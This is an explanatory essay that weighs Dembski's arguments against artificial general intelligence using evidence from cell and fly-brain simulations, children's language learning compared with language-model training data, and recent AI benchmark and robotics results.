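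The real cell takes about 105 minutes to grow and divide. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the simulated cycle was within two minutes of that on average. The simulation also matched laboratory measurements of how long messenger molecules last and how many ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, the cell contains. One run took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times as long as the real cell takes.

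The simulation tracked molecules but not their individual atoms, and the team repeatedly used experimental results to refine it, so its accuracy comes partly from fitting. *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life* (CLÉiRIGh, 2026) reports that the team also used placeholders for some genes whose function nobody knows. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that a computer can simulate a cell well enough to predict many of its properties at once. But JCVI-syn3A is about the simplest cell that can grow and divide by itself, and is much simpler than a human neuron, which has some 20,000 protein-coding genes.

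### Worm, fly and mouse

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain, down to some chosen level of detail. Building an emulation requires the brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, and recordings of its neurons' activity. Most of the figures below come from this report.

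| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Small patches, in patients |

#### The worm

Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work, but nobody has emulated a worm yet. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not learning or the search for chemicals that attract the worm. A newer model, BAAIWorm, moves in a realistic zigzag. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, which could predict neural activity for only about 20 seconds. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*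 (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movements from its neural activity, although each recording covers only some of the neurons.

The worm's connectome turned out to be a poor guide to its neural activity. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the connectome doesn't show, because neurons also release chemical messengers that reach other cells without a synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these messengers.

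#### The fruit fly

Researchers completed a connectome of an adult fly's brain in 2024. That year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model and predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

The model neurons are far simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's. Each adds up incoming signals, loses charge steadily, and fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest. With the model's settings, a single synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, so about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

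In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why neuroscientists objected. The brain model only chose between commands such as "go forward" and "groom", and the body's prebuilt controllers carried them out. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same behavior.

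In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. Worms have no legs, but the fly walked very realistically after the team trained a network to translate between the connectome and the body. All the learning took place in the translating network, and Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain.

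A better experiment therefore has to compare the real wiring with scrambled wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated all 172,433 cells in a connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord, using Shiu's settings and no training. Fixed rules linked the network to a simulated body. Twenty virtual flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour behind walls. With the real wiring, they reached 95 percent of the sources. When the team scrambled which neurons connected to which, but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections, the flies reached 18 percent.

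So the particular wiring matters, but it contributed less to navigation than the 95 percent figure suggests. One of the fixed rules determined which side the odour was on, and turned the fly based on a signal from the connectome for how strongly to approach or avoid the odour. In a simpler arena, flies without a mushroom body, the part of the brain that produces this signal, never reached an odour source. When the researchers manually set the signal to roughly its normal value, the same flies reached every source.

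Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven behaved as expected. The neuron that triggers an escape jump failed to activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron because the two communicate largely through an electrical junction, which the connectome doesn't record. When the team added the junction by hand, the pathway worked. An odour also activated 68 percent of the cells that encode smells in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. Most of these cells stayed active even without an odour, so punishing the simulated fly taught it to avoid a smell that hadn't been present. The fly learned properly only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent.

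#### The mouse

Researchers have a connectome of only one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped all of those connections, so the team estimated them from partial data. The project was a feat of computing, but it didn't produce a mouse's behaviour.

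Neural networks trained on recordings predict the activity of mouse neurons better, although they don't copy how the cortex works. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained one on the activity of visual neurons in mice watching videos. After some further training on recordings from a new mouse, the network could predict how that mouse's neurons would respond, even to kinds of images not in its training data.

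Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit on simulating a mouse brain than computing power. They estimate that a mouse brain made of simplified neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest graphics processors could hold.

### Chaos and typical behaviour

Dembski predicts that a neuron's behavior will soon diverge from that of any machine simulating it. This suggests chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to their starting conditions. A simple example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by one part in three thousand.

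| Step | Start at 0.3000 | Start at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

By step 14 the two are at opposite ends of the range. A small difference doubles at each step on average, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends accurate prediction by only about ten steps.

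But the long-run behaviour is easy to predict. From almost any starting value, the sequence averages 0.5, with about 20 percent of its values below 0.1 and 20 percent above 0.9. A simulation with small rounding errors still reproduces these proportions, even though its later values are all wrong. Small errors also make weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, but we can still predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January.

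Nonlinear systems don't have to be chaotic, either. If we replace the 4 in the formula with a 2, starting at 0.3 gives 0.42, 0.487 and 0.4997, and every other starting value between 0 and 1 also leads to 0.5. So even if neurons are nonlinear, errors in simulating them won't necessarily grow.

Real neurons also do not always respond the same way to the same input. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same steady current into neurons from a rat's cortex, and within a second the spike times drifted apart across trials. When they used a fluctuating current, which is closer to what a neuron receives in the brain, the spikes recurred at the same times to within a millisecond. It would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to match a neuron's spike times more closely than the neuron reproduces them across trials.

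The bacterium is similar, though its variation comes from random chemical events rather than chaos. No two simulated cells were alike, but Thornburg and colleagues could predict the average division and how much daughter cells vary.

Intelligence seems to need typical behaviour rather than an exact sequence of states. Someone who works out 7 × 8 on two different days gets 56 both times, although her neurons never fire in the same pattern. But the behaviour has to be typical of a brain with her knowledge and skills. The scrambled fly networks had the right number of neurons and connections and still failed at the task. A simulation with realistic average activity could likewise be unable to multiply.

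Even uploading, the transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer, wouldn't require an exact match to her brain. If her coffee had been slightly hotter this morning, her brain would now be in a different state, but she would still be the same person. The copy would need her memories and character, which is a much harder requirement than intelligence. Whether it would be conscious is a separate question.

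### What a simulation might leave out

Defenders of Dembski have better arguments than chaos, including one from chemistry. About 100 micrograms of LSD can change a person's perception for hours without changing the brain's wiring. In the discussion of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one commenter explains why leaving a signalling chemical out of a simulation could be worse than getting every neuron slightly wrong in a different way. Varied errors may largely cancel out, but a missing chemical makes every neuron wrong in the same way, so the whole brain may settle into a different pattern. Another commenter replies that researchers could find this kind of error in a small dish of neurons, since LSD affects those too. However, this would only work for chemicals the researchers thought to test.

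Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons in the human brain, are also missing from most models. Biologists long thought they mainly supported and fed neurons. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues found that glia in young zebrafish keep track of failed attempts to swim forward. After enough failures, the glia make the fish give up for a while. A model of only the fish's neurons would leave out part of how it decides to give up.

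Behaviour also depends on constant feedback through the body. When Minnick and colleagues replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position with its senses off, it reached 2 percent of the odour sources, compared with 94 percent from the same position with its senses on. In this experiment, a simulated body was able to provide the feedback.

The most ambitious reply is that there is no level below which a brain's details stop mattering. A laptop can run every game from an old console correctly by reproducing the console's exact digital logic, without simulating its atoms. Brains may have no equivalent level, so each simplification might leave out something that eventually matters, from the shape of a dendrite to the position of a single molecule. If Rosen is right that no computer model can fully capture an organism, such omissions are unavoidable in principle.

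There is good reason to doubt that a simulation must track the exact position of every molecule in the brain. Brains are warm and wet, and heat constantly knocks their molecules about at random. If reasoning depended on their exact positions, this would ruin it, so anything the brain does reliably must withstand a good deal of disturbance at that scale. This doesn't establish how much detail is enough, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as an open question that only experiments can settle. They recommend starting with small animals, in which researchers can measure nearly everything.

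### Intelligence without a copied brain

All these difficulties are more serious for uploading than for AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory she had never written down. It would then have failed as an upload, but this would not count against its intelligence, since nobody else knows her memories either.

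Kurzweil's claim that machines will match human abilities doesn't depend on emulating the brain, though his hope that people will one day live on as software requires something close to it. The systems that have come closest to human abilities so far copy very little from the brain. If neurons proved impossible to simulate, engineers could still look for other ways to make machines reason.

Dembski could respond that neurons may do something that no computer can do by any method, and that reasoning depends on it. If so, AGI on ordinary computers would also be impossible. But the failures that researchers have explained don't support this. The fly's escape pathway needed an electrical junction that was missing from the map, and its sense of smell improved when the team weakened one class of synapse. A computer can easily represent both the junction and the strength of the synapses once someone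 has measured them.

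## How much data children and machines need to learn

Machines may not have to copy the brain, but they need far more data to learn than children do. Dembski thinks this suggests that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's phrase "the poverty of the stimulus" to describe the gap between how little language children hear and how well they learn it.

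A standard example is how English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question. They move the second "is" to the front, as in "Is the man who is tall happy?" Short sentences such as "The man is happy" contain only one "is", so a child who had heard only those could just as well conclude that the first "is" moves. That rule would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake children hardly ever make. Chomsky inferred that children are born with some of the structure of language. Other linguists think children hear enough to learn the rule.

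Dembski says his point holds whoever is right, because children learn from vastly less data than neural networks do. But he exaggerates how little they need. He writes that children learn language even if they are neglected or deaf. Deaf children who are first exposed to a sign language late in childhood usually don't become fully fluent in it.

### Words heard and words read

Dembski estimates an upper limit for a child who takes in 200 words a minute, day and night, for ten years:

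200 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 10 ≈ 1.05 billion words.

He calls this a vast overestimate, and recent measurements confirm that it is. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 17 infants in 15 American homes, made for 12 to 14 hours a day and in most cases for more than two years. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight of these children and reports roughly 6 to 27 million words spoken near each of them. One child, called Coral in the paper, heard about 10 million words a year, and at that rate would have heard about 100 million by age ten. The microphones missed anything said outside the main rooms, but they also picked up speech that wasn't meant for the child.

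Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The table uses an estimate of about three-quarters of a word per token.

| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child of ten, Dembski's upper limit | 1.05 billion |
| Child of ten, at Coral's rate | About 100 million |
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | About 11 trillion |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | About 27 trillion |

More accurate figures strengthen Dembski's argument. Qwen3 trained on about 26,000 times as many words as his imaginary child heard, and about 270,000 times as many as a child like Coral would hear.

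But these totals show how much text developers chose to use, not how much a machine needs to learn English. The models also used that text to learn law, organic chemistry and dozens of other languages, which no ten-year-old knows.

Dembski's other example is driving. He reports that Tesla processes 160 billion video frames a day from its cars, many orders of magnitude more than a person needs to learn to drive. The size of the gap depends on whether we count only the person's driving lessons or everything they have seen. At 30 frames a second, 50 hours of lessons contain 5.4 million frames, and Tesla's daily total is about 30,000 times that. But a 16-year-old learner has already spent years watching things move. Sixteen years at 14 waking hours a day comes to about 9 billion frames, and Tesla's daily total is about 18 times that. Tesla still uses far more data, because it processes that total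 every day, but lessons are a small part of what a new driver has learned from.

### Training on a child's share of words

The best way to find out what a machine can learn from as much language as a child gets is to train it on no more than that. BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, has entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited repetition, so a model can go through its full training text at most ten times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

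Several tests measure what the models have learned. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world by checking whether the model's predictions change with the context. Entity tracking describes objects going in and out of boxes and checks whether the model can identify what each box contains at the end. GlobalPIQA covers everyday physical actions.

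In 2025, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on over 10,000 times as much text. BabyLM added a track for 2026 that covers English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best English BLiMP score with 100 million words as of May, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the best EWoK score. The figures for 10 million words come from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten leading entries on 8 September.

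| Test | Words allowed | Score from guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 100 million | 50 | 80.8 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 10 million | 50 | 73.1 |
| EWoK (world knowledge) | 100 million | 50 | 59.5 |
| Entity tracking | 10 million | About 20 | 29.4 |
| GlobalPIQA (physical sense) | 10 million | 37.5 | 40.7 |

People choose the expected sentence on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, about 89 percent of the time. A model with no built-in grammar can learn much, though not all, of English grammar from the number of words a ten-year-old has heard. This weakens the strongest versions of Chomsky's argument. The models learn far less about the world than about grammar. With 10 million words, they barely do better than guessing when tested on physical actions.

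Yang and colleagues suggest a reason. If a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can predict most of the words from their neighbours without keeping track of the key. Training therefore does little to teach it where things are. Their AI research system, Qiushi Engine, hid more of the nearby clues so that the model had to use earlier parts of the text. The resulting model led the 10-million-word track, but was only 0.45 points ahead of the best entry from outside the team.

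The models also miss what speakers imply. If a child asks for a biscuit and her father says that dinner is nearly ready, she knows the answer is no. Charpentier and colleagues cite a test of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant or saying too little. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

The contest only roughly imitates how children learn language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that researchers don't agree on what a realistic collection of text would contain, or on how well the tests measure knowledge of grammar. Only 29 million of the 100 million words in the standard collection are speech to children. Most of the rest come from children's books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. The models also get words already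 spelled out and separated, while a baby has to find them in a stream of sound.

### One child's eyes and ears

Other researchers have trained models on what a particular child saw or heard. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) describes an experiment with Sam, an Australian boy who wore a head camera at intervals between six months and two years old. Researchers at New York University used 61 hours of the video, about 1 percent of his waking life, and paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 things people said at the time.

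The network learned by moving its representations of a picture and a phrase closer together if they had occurred at the same moment, and further apart if they hadn't. Often the phrase didn't describe the picture. In one pair, Sam was looking at a shape sorter while a parent said, "You like the string." But a ball is in view more often when someone says "ball" than when nobody does, so the network could learn the right match over many scenes. When the researchers gave the network a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

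Dembski raises a similar problem with an example from the philosopher Willard Quine. A linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its running or some part of it. Sam's network shows that generic learning can rule out many wrong meanings, because running and rabbits don't always occur together, but it can't rule out "attached rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is. The network matched words with pictures, but the experiment didn't show that it could use the words in a sentence, as Sam could by the age of three.

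Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model on audio of the speech from each of their eight homes, day by day in the original order. Each model began with random weights, so it had no knowledge of sounds or words. It first learned to divide speech into short units and then to predict the next unit. The team counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted nearly all of the word's sound at least 15 times.

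Coral's model learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. It also learned nearly all of a standard list of 649 early words by 24 months, at about Coral's pace. Across all eight children, the model and the child reached the same vocabulary stages an average of 22 days apart. They matched this closely partly because the team adjusted three of the model's settings to fit each child.

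The models also had some advantages over the children. They were trained on clean synthetic speech made from the transcripts, without household noise. Each model needed 25 to 30 passes over past speech, which the team compares to the way sleeping brains replay memories. With only a tenth of Coral's daily speech, slightly less than an hour a day, the model learned none of the 649 words in two years. Children in quiet homes still learn to talk, so the model probably needs more speech than a child does. It also learned only how words sound and when to expect them, while Coral knew, for example, that a cup is something to drink from.

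Models have more trouble with video of ordinary life. The Turkish news report *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, from DonanımHaber, describes EgoBabyVLM, a test that uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras on children's heads. Models that combine vision and language did worse than expected on this messy footage. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says such systems find patterns well but don't acquire common sense or physical and social reasoning as a baby does.

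### What children start with

Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for more than 500 million years, and babies inherit the results, so a newborn's brain is not like a network with random weights. We can think of this inheritance as earlier training that a count of the words a child hears leaves out.

Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* reports that researchers in Dublin scanned 130 two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The babies' brain activity already reflected the category of an object as well as its appearance. Babies may inherit a visual system that is ready to sort objects, though they don't inherit a category for shopping carts. They could also have learned some of this from two months of looking.

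The genome's 800 million bytes limit how much a child can inherit in this way. An English word with its space takes about six bytes, so the whole genome could store about 130 million words of plain text, or perhaps a billion with very good compression. Qwen3 trained on 27 trillion words. The real limit is much lower, because only about a tenth of the genome shows signs that natural selection preserves it, and most of that tenth isn't specific to the brain. The egg and the womb also contribute something, but nothing comparable to a large body of text.

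Children can't inherit the equivalent of a language model's training text, but they could inherit a better way of learning, which may take very little information to describe. Suppose a network has to recognise a cup in any of 100 positions in a picture. A network that learns each position separately needs examples of cups in all of them. If its designer makes it use the same detectors everywhere, it needs examples in only one position. That rule takes a few lines of code and reduces the number of examples needed a hundredfold. Nobody knows how many rules like this the brain has.

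This explanation creates a problem for Dembski. If Chomsky's argument succeeds, it shows that children start with useful structure. Engineers might still be able to reproduce that structure, whether it came from evolution or a designer.

### Senses, choices and examples

Children also learn from much more than words. The optic nerves have about two million fibres. If each carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received

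2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Yann LeCun has used this calculation to argue that a small child has taken in about as much data as a large language model. Qwen3's training text comes to roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes at four bytes a token. Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, though. Blind children also learn to speak well, so sight can't be the whole explanation, although they learn by touching and moving things too.

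So far, adding pictures hasn't helped small language models much. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 track for text with images beat the organisers' models, and in 2025 the only entry scored below them. Charpentier and colleagues say the way they supplied the images may partly explain these results.

Children also choose what to learn about. They pick things up, drop them and ask what they are called. Herald Business' *Curiosity made robots learn like children* describes simulated robots that learned to follow commands. One group earned points only for completing tasks. The other also earned points for actions with unexpected results and for moving in new ways. After 60,000 rounds of training, the first group succeeded 41 percent of the time and the second 85.1 percent. Midway through training, the second group had neglected its tasks and wandered about, but what it learned then seems to have helped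 later. There is less evidence of such a benefit for language. In BabyLM's 2025 challenge, models in the track that allowed them to learn from a larger model's feedback generally scored lower than models in the track that only read text.

Once trained, large language models can also learn efficiently, picking up a new task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Part of the mechanism is a circuit called an induction head. If a story introduces a character named Velda Quorn and "Velda" comes up again, the circuit finds the earlier "Velda" and makes "Quorn" more likely to follow. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and sample sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

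This ability takes a lot of training to develop. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found induction heads only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than BabyLM's rules allow even with ten passes through the data. Large models therefore learn inefficiently at first and much more efficiently later. A new driver is similar in needing only 50 hours of lessons after 16 years of visual experience, although a person's early experience contains far fewer words than a large model's training data.

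### Whether needing more data sets a limit

Children and language models clearly learn in different ways, but the evidence suggests that the difference in their efficiency is one of degree, because ordinary design changes reduce it. In the 2025 BabyLM contest, GPT-2, an older design, averaged 55.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT, a newer design, averaged 63.0 after training on the same 100 million words. Progress is not steady, since no contestant in that track beat GPT-BERT, which had won the year before. If human learning depended on something no machine could have, we might expect better designs to stop helping at some point, but a few years of small contests can't show whether they will.

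Needing more data also doesn't by itself limit what a learner can achieve. Suppose one learner's error rate after *n* examples is 1/*n* and another's is 1,000/*n*. To get down to one error in 10,000, the first needs 10,000 examples and the second needs 10 million. With enough data, the second can reach any level of accuracy that the first can. AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for fifty years, and it became better than any human.

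The comparison assumes that enough examples exist and that the slower learner keeps improving. Chess programs can generate as many games as they need, but nobody can produce a million pandemics for a machine to learn from. A slow learner may also stop improving too early, for instance if its data leave out something it needs, such as how a rusty lid feels as it loosens.

Dembski could make a better argument from the definition of AGI. Learning something new from very little evidence is itself a cognitive task, and people do it all the time. A machine that needed a million examples to learn each new job would not match human ability across all tasks, even if it eventually did each job well. It could have years of training beforehand, since people do too, but the finished system would then have to learn unfamiliar things quickly. Machines can sometimes do this, as Gemini did with Kalamang from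 a single book.

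## The record of AI systems in use

René Descartes argued in the *Discourse on Method* (1637) that no machine could cope with every unfamiliar task as people do. In a passage Dembski quotes, Descartes calls intelligence "a universal instrument that can meet all contingencies". A machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, Descartes wrote, so no machine could have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. Dembski calls this limit domain specificity, meaning that a system is competent only at the kind of task people built or trained it for.

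Turing answered part of Descartes's objection in 1936. He showed that a single Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of the other machine's rules. One arrangement of parts is therefore enough for every computation, and a phone uses the same parts to play chess and to plot a route. But somebody had to write both programs, so Turing's result leaves open whether a machine can take on tasks that nobody programmed it to do.

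If the argument from biology is right and general intelligence depends on something only organisms have, machines may keep getting better at particular tasks, but their competence shouldn't spread to tasks nobody prepared them for.

### Dembski's markers

In 2002 Dembski complained that neural networks and evolutionary programs had yet to write a Chopin prelude, get beyond a three-year-old's grasp of language or deal with the frame problem. In 2024 he asked for a system that could learn all games, and imagined a robot that could also speak English, drive safely, make music and art, and do plumbing and electrical work. Such a robot, he said, would take us a long way toward AGI.

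| Marker | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Chopin prelude | Machines write convincing imitations, but nobody has an agreed test of quality |
| Language above a three-year-old's level | Met, judged by performance |
| The frame problem | Rarely a difficulty in short tasks, though related mistakes occur in long ones |
| One system that learns many games | Met for unfamiliar computer games |
| One robot with many trades | Not met |

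AI systems met the language marker first. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader has to work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". By 2019 language models answered about 90 percent of the original questions correctly, and today's models can summarise a contract or explain a joke. Dembski could still deny that the models understand any of it, but he would then be making a claim about more than their performance.

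Dembski's music marker depends on what he means by composing "from scratch, not just by copying". In the 1990s the composer David Cope wrote a program that produced a mazurka in Chopin's style. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had it played at the Eastman School of Music, many listeners took it for real Chopin. The program recombined patterns from Chopin's scores, so Dembski could fairly exclude it. But Chopin borrowed too, and his 24 preludes follow Bach's plan of writing one in every key. Passing for Chopin is also easier than writing something pianists will still want to play in two hundred years.

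### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a robot reasons by logic, knows 100 facts about a room and can perform 50 actions. Its programmers have to tell it what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Painting the wall doesn't move the chair, for example. That could take up to 50 × 100 = 5,000 statements, nearly all of them about facts that stay the same. By the early 1990s, logicians had found much more compact ways to express what an action leaves unchanged.

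Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a thinker can ignore what is irrelevant without first examining it. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Jaeger's argument about relevance concerns the same problem, which he thinks only organisms can solve.

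Language models have learned from text which consequences usually matter, so they handle Dennett's story easily without working through a list of possible side effects. They do worse when the relevant facts are scattered. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test built from office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of messages, emails and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks. The stronger models handled the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. People miss such details too, so the 3 percent figure doesn't measure how far the models were behind people.

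### Unfamiliar games

Dembski demands a system that plays many games. He anticipates that engineers could meet this demand by joining a chess program to programs for Minecraft and Polytopia, but he rightly says such a "kludge" would teach us nothing about how to build a general learner. Even AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each of its three games.

In 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that used the same weights to play video games, describe pictures and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. But it had trained on examples of all of them, so its scores didn't show that a machine could learn a new game by itself.

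ARC-AGI-3 tests that more directly. Players get small computer games without instructions and have to work out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying the model beat the foundation's baseline for human efficiency on 96 percent of the levels.

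MindStudio, a software company, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. The chart therefore overstates how much models improved. The adapter hardly makes the comparison with people unfair, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A more serious doubt is that Astra may have practised on similar games, which would make these more familiar. The foundation itself warned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine can't learn a game without being prepared for it.

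### Robots

Dembski wrote in 2024 that AI robots were "unable to play a decent game of table tennis". That August, a DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. According to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026), Sony's robotic arm, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players in its first trials but lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, under official competition rules, Ace beat seven ranked professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world.

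Ace refutes Dembski's claim about table tennis but supports his point about domain specificity, because table tennis is all it does. General-purpose models have made less progress with physical tasks. On RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 64.9 percent for the company's newest model and 27.6 percent for its predecessor. That is a large gain, but mistakes in a simulation cause no physical damage. There is no comparable result for plumbing or electrical work in an unfamiliar house.

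These gaps matter less for AGI than for Dembski's imagined robot, because AGI requires matching people only at cognitive tasks. A machine that could diagnose a leak and explain the repair would show a plumber's judgement, even if it lacked the dexterity to do the work. Dembski describes similar machines in his short story *Requiem for an Artificial Superintelligence*, set in a future in which AGI arrives and mathematical problems are solved one by one, but "embodiment remained poor". The story doesn't show that he has changed his mind, but it separates intellectual ability from bodily skill in a way that his 2024 essay did not.

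### Paid work

Most jobs lack the clear rules of games, so Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed. The projects came from 23 categories of work and included animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and in total the projects took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000.

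Each agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They judge the whole result, because work that satisfies a checklist can still be poor design. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues keep the 230 projects used for scoring private so that the answers stay out of training data.

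In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. This seemed to support Dembski, because models that did very well on exams could hardly ever finish a real job. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, or about 95 of the 230 private projects. Its predecessor had scored 17.9 percent. One system can now do professional work in a wide range of fields, although it still fails on most of the projects.

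It isn't clear how a person would score across all 23 categories. A typical freelancer might do much worse than 41 percent, because each project is judged against a specialist's work and few animators could also design a building. But people can train for a new profession, and AGI, as defined here, has to match human ability across all tasks, so it would have to do both the animator's work and the architect's.

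The projects are also more self-contained than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, anything that required talking to a client, and work such as search-engine marketing whose results take time to appear. The brief had to contain everything an agent needed. Epoch AI, a research group, instead tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, in which models have to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

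### Uneven ability

A single model can look close to AGI or far from it, depending on the test. The figures below are for GPT-6 Astra. The first two come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic's comparison.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar computer games (ARC-AGI-3) | 99.9% |
| The hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test (FrontierMath) | 98% |
| Simulated robot tasks (RoboDojo Sim) | 29.8% |
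| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 20.8% |

The percentages measure different things, but no human professional would have this pattern of strengths. Someone who could solve nearly all the mathematics problems would be one of the best mathematicians alive, and we would expect that person to be able to make a good slide presentation.

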